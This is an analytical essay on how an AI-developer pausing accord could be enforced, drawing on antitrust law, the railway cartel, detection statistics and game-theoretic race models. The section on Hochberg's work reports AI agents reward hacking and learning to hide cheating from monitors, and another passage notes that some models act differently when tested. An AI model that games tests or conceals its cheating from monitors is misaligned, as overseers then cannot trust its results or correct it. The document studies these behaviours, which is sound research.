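The White House Accord does not require any company to stop work on a model that proves dangerous. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would, which they call coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of American competition law, sets out its five steps:

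1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, pauses work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and add safeguards.
5. Developers resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

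A failed test harms a developer much less if its rivals have to stop too, because it doesn't fall behind while it waits. But the rivals must then pause for a failure that wasn't theirs, which gives them a reason to dispute the result or keep working in secret.

### From public pressure to law

A developer breaches the scheme by carrying on after it fails a test, not by failing the test itself. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who would notice a breach and who could penalize the developer for it.

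| Version | Who would find a breach | Who would impose the cost | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Employees, journalists or rivals, if anyone | Customers and the public | Low |
| Contract between developers | An outside tester and the other parties | The other parties, by suing or ending their own pause | High |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor, within the limits of its contracts | Medium |
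| Legal requirement | A regulator | The state | None for obeying the law |

Public pressure has a poor record of getting labs to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Under a contract, each developer would hire an outside tester and promise to tell the others if its model failed. A shared auditor would test every member's models itself, so it would not depend on developers to report failures. To check that training had stopped after a failure, the auditor would also need continuing access to every member's computing records, including those of members whose own models had passed.

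### The dressmakers' court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se, and a contract to stop developing and releasing AI models looks like such an agreement.

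A company that pauses on its own is safe under Section 1, which requires an agreement. The shared auditor is a harder case. Felstead thinks developers could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion. Courts have accepted that some industries, such as sports leagues, need common rules to have a product at all. But one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement.

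Adding penalties makes the legal problem worse. In the 1930s, many American dress designers belonged to the Fashion Originators' Guild, which tried to stop the sale of cheap copies. Patents and copyright did not protect their designs, so the Guild enforced its own code. Members refused to supply shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals with a right of appeal, audited members' books and fined members who sold to blacklisted shops.

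In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild and held that its evidence of reasonable methods made no difference. The Court also objected that the Guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments. A trade-style AI accord, with an auditor, a complaints panel, a scale of fines and a way to cut off a violator's chips, would have most of the same parts.

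Developers could answer that they would be protecting the public, whereas the Guild was protecting its sales. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an association of engineers, whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Later rulings have also treated private punishment less harshly. In 1985 the Court declined to automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member, since the cooperative had not been shown to have market power. If an accord covered nearly all frontier developers, they could hardly claim to lack market power.

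Even the warning to other developers carries some risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 even without proof of an agreement on prices. When a developer gives notice that its model has failed a test, competitors also learn that the model's release will be late.

Federal agencies, state governments and customers can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe $1.2 billion instead of $400 million. The Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first member of a cartel that reports it. If prosecutors treated a pause as a cartel, a developer that wanted to leave could gain by informing on the others.

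The first lawsuit over a pausing agreement came before any developer had signed one. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the favourable public replies from the other companies' leaders that day. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. An essay and some replies are weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows that a real one would quickly be challenged in court.

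The president's signature on the White House Accord would not settle whether it complies with competition law. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The accord is probably legally safer than a pausing agreement mainly because it does not limit anyone's output or punish anyone.

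### What an exemption or a mandate would change

Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk than a pause. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) expects that courts would probably uphold joint testing, shared reports of accidents and near misses, and jointly built models for safety research. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit.

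In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, wants the agencies to presume that AI research ventures help competition if the partners keep to activities such as research, testing and validation. This presumption would protect joint testing but not a joint pause. The table compares the main proposals.

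| Change | What it would make safer | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines, or a Justice Department letter on one plan | Joint tests, and perhaps a narrowly defined pause | Lawsuits by customers and states; a later government could reverse it |
| Use of the existing law on joint research | Research and testing, with no tripling of damages | Pauses, because the law excludes limits on output |
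| An exception for pauses in that law | Temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger | Agreements that a court still finds unreasonable |
| An exemption for sharing information on risks | Telling rivals about a failed test | The agreement to stop, and any penalty |
| A law that requires a pause | Stopping when the law says so | Any further private agreement |

The exemption for sharing information would copy a 2015 law that lets companies warn each other about cyberattacks. Amodei asked for a similarly narrow waiver "for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill.

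Opposition to an antitrust exemption is strong in government and among competition experts. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors.

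A legal mandate would answer much of this criticism, because the companies would not set the limit themselves. It would also largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Unlike an exemption, it would bind developers that would never join voluntarily. An exemption would only permit penalties, which the members would still have to agree on and impose.

### Penalties that remain

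Without an exemption, developers could still face several kinds of penalty, but most are weak or in someone else's hands.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | An independent holder of the money | Rivals who set the terms together face the Guild's problem |
| Contract damages | A court | The contract must be lawful, and the sum must reflect the loss |
| Loss of certification | An auditor or standards body | It matters only if customers or governments require the certificate |
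| Loss of insurance | Each insurer | Rich developers can do without it |
| Fines | A state or the European Union | Small compared with the value of a lead |
| Loss of chips or market access | Mainly governments | Governments may have other aims |

Contract law has a rule like the WTO's rule of equivalence. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that punishes a breach instead of reasonably estimating the other parties' loss. Contract damages, like penalties under equivalence, would therefore leave out the danger to the public.

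Certification is legally risky if members act on it together. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association that had refused to approve its product. The suit could proceed because gas companies in the association would not supply gas for unapproved burners. An AI auditor would face less legal risk if it published its results and let each customer and insurer draw its own conclusions.

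California's 2025 frontier AI law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer does not follow its own published safety framework. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. In Gan's model, a secret lead is worth roughly $900 million a day to a company valued at $1 trillion, so it would earn back the California fine in under two minutes. If the company had $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, less than two days' gain. Fines of this size are better suited to deterring late reports and skipped tests than a breach that wins the race. Larger fines would give developers more reason to hide breaches.

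### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

A government can quickly impose a much heavier penalty. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

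But the department was not enforcing an agreement among developers. Export controls govern who may obtain a technology, and the White House Accord did not yet exist. The government could use the same power to enforce a future accord, but only if it used it against developers who broke the rules and not against those who followed them. If a company faces a 10 percent chance of losing its models whether or not it complies, the threat gives it no reason to comply. Trade penalties deter because governments know in advance what will trigger them, whereas the US government has kept its rules for frontier models private.

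### Punishing risk or punishing broken promises

Governments also have to decide whether to punish every developer that takes risks or only those that promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model of a short race between two developers. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed, s. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, or shares it in a tie. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

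In the main example, s is 1.5, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to win it. Ignoring the small costs and earnings along the way, two safe developers make 50 each per round, and two unsafe ones make 75 × (1 − p) each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one makes 150 × (1 − p), and the safe one makes nothing.

Two developers are therefore better off if both are unsafe when

75 × (1 − p) > 50, or p < 1 − 1/s = 0.33

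A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 25 from safe work and 112.5 × (1 − p) from unsafe work. It prefers safe work when

25 > 112.5 × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s) = 0.78

| Risk of losing everything (p) | Better for the two developers | What spreads without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
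| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Sanctions are needed only in the middle range of risk. In the model, a sanction slows the unsafe developer, for example from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, and a rival that imposes the sanction slows down too. When Han and colleagues apply sanctions to all unsafe work, and each sanction slows the violator a lot and the punisher only a little, developers also become safe across much of the low-risk range, where both would earn more by moving fast. When a sanction slows the punisher as much as the violator, unsafe work remains common in much of the middle range.

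Sanctions that apply only to developers who pledged to be safe avoid both problems. In the lower part of the middle range, the successful strategy is to pledge, work safely with anyone else who pledges, punish a partner who cheats, and work unsafely alongside anyone who refuses to pledge. A developer that refuses gains no advantage over one that is willing. At a risk of 60 percent, two pledgers earn 50 each and two refusers earn 30 each, so pledging spreads. At 20 percent, the refusers earn 60 each, so refusing spreads. The approach's main attraction is that nobody has to know the true risk in advance to set the rule. If punishment is weak, however, some developers pledge and then cheat.

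The model's idea of beneficial risk-taking leaves out the public, because a disaster costs only the developer that caused it. If each disaster also cost outsiders as much as it cost the developer, unsafe work would be worthwhile overall only when

75 × (1 − p) − 75 × p > 50, or p < 0.17

If outsiders lost ten times as much as the developer, the limit would be 3 percent. Developers would still refuse to pledge at any risk below 33 percent, since they would not bear the outsiders' losses. Voluntary pledges with sanctions therefore suit risks that fall mainly on developers. For the catastrophes an accord is meant to prevent, some rules would have to bind companies that never pledged.

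The model also assumes that developers can see a breach and punish it during the race. In the United States, a company that slowed a rival for breaking a pledge would be taking the same kind of private action as the Guild. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution punishes pledge-breakers instead, and that version would be easier to reconcile with competition law.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

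A safety standard can also do harm if it is too low and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for medicine. Both invest in safety because safer products earn more, and they share the revenue.

Suppose a developer and a specialist split revenue equally, each point of safety brings in 4, and a company that adds x points pays x². Each company gets 2 per point, so it earns the most by adding one point. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 1.6. Because of this rule, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard, which lowers safety from 2 to 1.6. The developer then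 earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, more than before, while the specialist's profit falls to 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64.

Setting standards for both companies can prevent this. If the developer must reach 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 points and earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. Both are better off than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

An accord could make the same mistake by certifying finished products without checking the models inside them. The result depends on buyers paying for safety, since that gives the developer a reason to invest in it. If buyers can't judge how safe a model is, as Askell and colleagues expect, the developer would have invested little anyway, and a weak standard would do less damage.

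## Punishment when breaches are hard to see: a railway cartel and hidden AI research

In the early 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast ran an open cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, which American law did not yet forbid. The committee announced an official freight rate, which averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds, and members promised not to undercut it. Each had a strong reason to break that promise, because once a company had paid for its track, an extra wagonload of grain cost little to carry.

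The cartel started with three members and later had as many as five. Its organizer, Albert Fink, hired people to count the wagons leaving Chicago, so every member knew how much grain the others carried. But as Ellison (2022) explains in a lecture, no member knew what the others actually charged. A railway could post the official rate and privately offer a big customer a discount. Another railway with half-empty wagons could not tell whether it had lost business to a secret discount or to bad luck.

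AI developers would face a similar puzzle under an accord. If one company's models improved faster than expected, the company might have broken a shared limit on research or just had a good idea.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show how a cartel can hold together despite such doubts. In their model, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. The railways had the opposite problem, with visible quantities and hidden prices, but in both cases the figure that everyone can see depends partly on rivals' conduct and partly on chance. The cartel works as follows:

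1. The firms agree to restrict output, and they choose a trigger price.
2. They keep restricting output as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger.
3. If it falls below, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel, for a fixed number of periods.
4. They then return to restricted output.

A firm that secretly produces more earns more at first, but it also pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price is right and the price war is long enough, the extra risk outweighs the extra profit, so no firm cheats. But a week of weak demand can also push the price below the trigger. The firms then start a price war even though they know that nobody cheated. If they ignored such drops, a firm could cheat and expect the others to blame weak demand, which would make cheating profitable again.

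Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. Cooperation lasts an average of 40 weeks before each price war, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time punishing its members even if none of them cheats.

### What the railway records show

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested this account on 328 weeks of railway data, from January 1880 to April 1886. In one of his equations, the amount of grain the railways carried depends on the freight rate and on whether the Great Lakes were free of ice, since ships were a cheaper alternative. In the other, the freight rate depends on the amount of grain and on whether the cartel was cooperating that week. Porter first identified the price wars from press reports, and then used a statistical method to infer them from prices and shipments. He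 rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone could explain the data.

*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) repeated Porter's analysis. The price differences in the table follow from its estimates and compare weeks with the same amount of grain.

| How to identify price wars | Weeks of cooperation | Freight rate during cooperation |
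|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 203 of 328 (62%) | 44% higher than in price wars |
| Statistical method | 246 of 328 (75%) | 87% higher than in price wars |

The cartel therefore switched between high and low prices, and its low-price periods took up roughly as much time as in Green and Porter's example. But the two methods date the price wars differently. For 1881, the press reports imply 15 weeks of cooperation and the statistical method implies 26.

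Whether the price wars began without any cheating is less certain. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory. According to his later lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022), price wars were somewhat more likely after unexpectedly low demand or when one railway had an unusually large share of the traffic. These effects were too weak to deter cheating, and he also found signs of real secret discounts. Mariuzzo and Walsh trace the price wars to unexpected changes in New York grain prices, which no railway caused. The cartel probably punished members for bad luck and still failed to stop all the cheating.

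### Alarms in honest years

Suppose the members of an AI accord check every month for signs of a breach, and the check gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when everyone complies. If the months are independent, the chance of a year without any alarm is

0.95¹² = 0.54

so 46 percent of compliant years contain at least one alarm. If the members check five developers separately, with the same error rate for each, the figure rises to 95 percent.

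Most alarms can be false even when some developers do cheat. Suppose a breach occurs in 20 of every 1,000 monthly checks, and the check detects half of these breaches but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 cases. That gives 10 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. As an accord deters more breaches, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

Members could respond as Green and Porter's firms do and suspend the accord for everyone after each alarm. In the payoff table from the first section, each party receives 3 under mutual restraint and 1 under mutual breach, while a party that breaches alone receives 5. If everyone complies, an alarm comes every 20 months on average. If one party always breaches and the check catches it half the time, an alarm comes every two months. With a three-month suspension, the average monthly payoffs are

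Complying: (20 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 23 = 2.74

Breaching: (2 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 2.60

A patient party therefore complies. If the suspension lasts only two months, complying brings 2.82 and breaching brings 3, so the accord fails. The table shows how the shortest effective suspension depends on the chance of catching a breach.

| Chance of catching a breach each month | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of time a compliant accord is suspended |
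|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 months | 9% |
| 50% | 3 months | 13% |
| 25% | 7 months | 26% |
| 10% | No length is enough | – |

In the last row, a party that always breaches sets off twice as many alarms as one that complies. But between suspensions it earns 4 a month more than it would under mutual breach, compared with 2 more for the complying party, so it comes out ahead however long the suspension lasts.

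False alarms give members a good reason to want short suspensions, especially in AI, where every developer drops its restraint at once during a suspension. But shorter suspensions deter less, and members need longer ones when detection is poor.

Fines have the same problem, though they spare the other members. In Gan's model, a secret lead of one month is worth about $27 billion to a company valued at $1 trillion. Suppose a developer pays a fine whenever an alarm points to it. A breach raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 50 percent, so the fine must be at least

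$27 billion / (0.50 − 0.05) = $60 billion

An honest developer would then pay an average of $3 billion a month, or $36 billion a year, for breaches it did not commit. Few companies would join on those terms. A $10 billion fine would lower that average to $6 billion a year, but a month's breach would then raise the expected fine by only $4.5 billion, a sixth of what the breach is worth.

Members could also ask less of each other. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best if it gives up some profit in normal times, because firms then have less to gain from cheating and price wars can be rarer or shorter. An AI accord could set a looser speed limit, which would be easier to enforce but would leave less time for safety work.

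### What outsiders can see of a developer

Breaches of a tariff agreement are usually easy to see, because governments publish their tariffs and importers pay them at the border. An AI developer's conduct ranges from actions almost as visible as a tariff to actions that leave no outside trace.

| What a developer does | What outsiders can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Builds large data centres | Their location and rough size, from construction and power supply | What the chips are running |
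| Buys advanced chips | Approximate quantities, because few companies make them | Rented or resold chips |
| Releases a model | What it can do, by testing it | How the developer built it |
| Does algorithmic research | What the developer publishes | Small experiments and unpublished methods |
| Uses models internally | What the developer or its staff disclose | Most of what those models can do |
| Tests for dangers | The results in published safety reports | Tests that the developer skipped or cut short |
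| Applies safeguards | How well they work in public products | Whether they apply to internal use |

Algorithmic research, the search for better ways to train and run models, is especially hard to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips can provide. That is more chips than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

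A secret discovery is worth much less if the developer cannot use it on a large scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only in large training runs. To test or exploit its discovery, a developer will therefore eventually need many chips, which are easier to find and monitor than the research itself.

A competitor that judged a developer by its released models could also underestimate the developer's progress, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. The competitor would know little about how the developer used those unreleased models, for example to speed up its own research.

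### Ways to look inside

Scher, who works on the MIRI Technical Governance Team, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five concern the use of known chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. A few, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Companies could not use all 28 themselves, since only a state can issue search warrants or intercept communications.

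Whistleblowing is among the most promising ways to detect breaches and needs little new technology. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An accord could offer similar rewards, along with anonymity and protection from dismissal. But someone has to know about the breach and be willing to report it. A small team is easier to keep quiet than a large one, and AI systems may soon do research that used to need many people.

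Resident auditors would see more of the daily work. The NRC has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and embedded evaluators could do similar work at AI developers, though they could still miss experiments on outside computers. A cheaper alternative is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This makes lying riskier for managers, particularly if a false statement is a crime, but Scher expects the signed statements to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

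An AI system could also screen a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents. It could report that a program contains a forbidden training method without showing the program to a human inspector, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the developer submitted all of its code, that nobody could trick the system, and that the system did not sabotage the review.

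To address small, hidden experiments, inspectors could review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A developer that made a discovery on a few secret chips could not use it on a monitored cluster without explaining where it came from. The review would not cover training in secret data centres. Inspectors would also need a reliable record of which methods already existed when the rules took effect, and they could mistake an honest improvement for a forbidden one.

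Testing models for unexplained improvements requires less access to a developer's research. If a model is much better than its training should allow, someone may have broken the rules. But researchers cannot yet accurately predict a model's abilities from the computing power and data used to train it, and some models recognize tests and behave differently during them. Scher therefore treats a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

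An accord could apply the same principle to every alarm and penalize a developer only after an inspection. Suppose inspectors confirm 80 percent of the real breaches that set off an alarm, and wrongly find against 2 percent of innocent developers. A breach then leads to a fine with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a month, while an honest developer's chance is only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The fine needed to deter a month's lead is

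$27 billion / (0.4 − 0.001) = about $68 billion

This is more than the $60 billion fine without inspections, but an honest developer would pay only about $0.8 billion a year on average instead of $36 billion. It would be wrongly fined in only about 1 percent of years. Inspections would help more than milder penalties, as long as developers kept the records inspectors needed and the inspection finished before the lead became too large.

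Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for governments and is unsure how easily they could verify research restrictions. Inspectors would have an easier task under an accord among known companies because they would know where to start, but each company could decide what to put in the records.

### When penalties reward concealment

A developer that expects a penalty can respond by complying or by hiding the breach better. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) studies this choice in AI systems. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. A developer may then add a monitor and withhold the reward when the monitor detects cheating.

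In Hochberg's model, success brings a reward of 1, cheating costs k, and hiding it costs a further c. Let p_open be the monitor's chance of catching open cheating and p_hidden its smaller chance of catching hidden cheating. The average payoffs are

Open cheating: 1 − p_open − k

Hidden cheating: 1 − p_hidden − k − c

Hidden cheating pays more than open cheating when

p_open − p_hidden > c

Hiding is therefore worthwhile if the loss from hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 20 percent of hidden cheating, and that k is 0.05 and c is 0.1.

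| | No penalty | Reward withheld if caught | Reward withheld, plus a fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to hide its cheating. Once the developer withholds the reward, hidden cheating yields 0.6 more than open cheating, and a fine widens the gap to 1.3. As training shifts the agent towards hidden cheating, the monitor raises fewer alarms, so the developer may think the penalty has worked.

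If the agent is confident it can solve a task honestly, the penalty can make honest work its best choice. But on an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so hidden cheating is the better choice whenever its payoff is above zero. If the only penalty is losing the reward, the monitor in the example would have to catch more than 85 percent of hidden cheating to prevent this. A fine could also work, but the amount needed rises with the false-alarm rate. The fine must exceed 3.25 times the reward if the monitor never accuses an honest agent, and about 4.3 times the reward if it does so 5 percent of the time. At 20 percent, no fine is large enough, because honest agents would be fined as often as hidden cheats.

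The evidence from real AI systems is mixed. Hochberg cites an experiment in which researchers penalized a model for revealing its intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. He also reanalyzed 266 training runs from an earlier study, in which developers penalized models that a deception detector flagged. Of 119 runs with low detector scores, 75 still produced programs that did much worse on hidden tests than on the visible one. But the largest gaps became less common as penalties rose, from 21 of 29 runs without a penalty to 13 of 90 with the heaviest. These results show that a low detector score can be misleading, but not that heavier penalties made concealment worse.

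Hochberg proposes five remedies for AI developers. Most have a plausible counterpart in an accord between companies, although his model does not cover companies.

| Remedy for AI systems | Counterpart for companies |
|---|---|
| Repair the test so that cheating earns nothing | Keep developers from using forbidden discoveries in large training runs |
| Reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, and check some reports | Reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own breach, and check that the report is complete |
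| Combine monitors that look at different evidence | Combine computing records, code reviews and reports from staff |
| Keep an independent monitor out of training | Have a second auditor check a sample of the first auditor's work |
| Report failures and fixes to an independent body | Apply the same duty to breaches of the accord |

The first remedy doesn't depend on detection because it removes the gain from cheating. The second resembles the ozone treaty's treatment of Russia, which reported that it would miss its deadline and received help along with restrictions. A developer that can confess and get more time has less reason to hide a missed safety test. But if the consequences of confessing are too mild, developers may break the rules on purpose and report the breach afterwards, just as agents in the model may report solvable tasks as impossible.

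The independent monitor is harder to copy. In the model, it detects more hidden cheating than the monitor used in training, so a developer can compare how often each raises an alarm. If 30 percent of tasks involve hidden cheating, and the two monitors catch 20 and 60 percent of it, their alarm rates differ by 12 percentage points. That gap is easy to see across thousands of tasks, but five developers would commit too few breaches to compare alarm rates this way. A second auditor would instead have to look for specific breaches that the first had missed.

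The condition for concealment applies to companies because it depends only on gains, costs and the chance of detection, but concealment develops differently in companies. Training changes an AI agent's behaviour gradually, so hidden cheating may take time to spread, whereas a company's managers can read the rules and plan how to evade them from the first day. Managers also face difficulties that the agents in the model do not, since they may have to mislead auditors, keep false records and trust their employees to stay silent. Rewards for whistleblowers and criminal penalties for false statements make concealment harder and riskier, so they can deter hidden breaches without adding to the fines that honest developers pay after a false alarm. These measures will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer employees will know enough to report a breach.

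## Punishment when rivals move fast: two models of an agreed slowdown

A limit on speed holds only if the members can find a breach and respond before the violator's lead becomes decisive. In autumn 2026 economists published two models of this problem. In both, if one party breaks the limit, the other stops observing it too, and they return to racing. This penalty is the counterpart of suspending trade concessions, because the injured party takes back restraint it had granted.

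### Three levels of danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two firms that each choose how fast to advance their AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold marks how capable AI can become before it outruns safety knowledge and institutions. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk tends to grow as that firm gets further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

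Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 20 percent a year if both race and by 10 percent if both pace. Racing together adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer to race if the hazard above the threshold is less than 10 percent a year.

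A leader that slows down alone loses more, because it gives up half of its 40 percent, or 20 points, and gets nothing back while its rival keeps going. Against a rival that never slows, pacing is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 20 percent. The table gives the value of each outcome in years of current profit, with future profits discounted at 30 percent a year. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

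| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 5.0 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

When the risk is 5 percent, no threat can keep the firms pacing, because each can secure more profit by racing. The public might find that risk intolerable, but the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the wider damage.

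At 25 percent, the danger alone deters both firms, as in Barrett's case of a known climate threshold, where "nature herself enforces an agreement".

In the middle range, each firm wants to pace only if the other does, so a race can continue just because both expect it to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows would lose only 1.5 percent of its value by pacing until the rival caught up, but that is enough to keep it racing.

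Patience matters less here than in the repeated games of the first section. With a constant hazard, the boundaries of 10 and 20 percent do not depend on the discount rate. Heijnen and Dam (2018) likewise found in *Catastrophe and Cooperation* that when a climate catastrophe would end the game, there is no general guarantee that sufficiently patient countries can sustain the best outcome. Faster safety research helps more than patience. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, pacing would reduce growth less, and the boundaries would fall to 5 and 10 percent.

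Starting late makes pacing harder. Firms already above the threshold have to wait for safety to catch up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 15 percent, two equally advanced firms prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is shorter than about a year.

### How the threat works, and how secrecy weakens it

The simplest threat is to keep to the agreed pace as long as the other firm does, and to race forever after any breach. In the middle range, this threat is enough to sustain the agreement if each firm sees the other's progress immediately, because a firm that breaks away gives up an agreement worth 5.0 for a race worth 4.0.

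A milder response can also work. The firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and then both firms pace again. The violator loses its lead, but the agreement survives, much as trade retaliation stops once the breach ends.

Fudenberg and Koh show, however, that under some conditions in the middle range, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. An accord that served only its members' profits might therefore allow some risky development.

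Secrecy weakens the threat of punishment because AI developers have internal models that are more capable than their public ones. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only when the other releases a model, a fixed time after developing it. A violator can then race unnoticed for that long. With a one-year lag, it gains half a year of full-speed progress over a compliant firm that is still pacing. The compliant firm cannot win this back by racing, because the violator is also at full speed.

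With a hazard of 15 percent and a lag of L years, a breach is worth

6.67 − 2.67 × e^(−0.15 × L)

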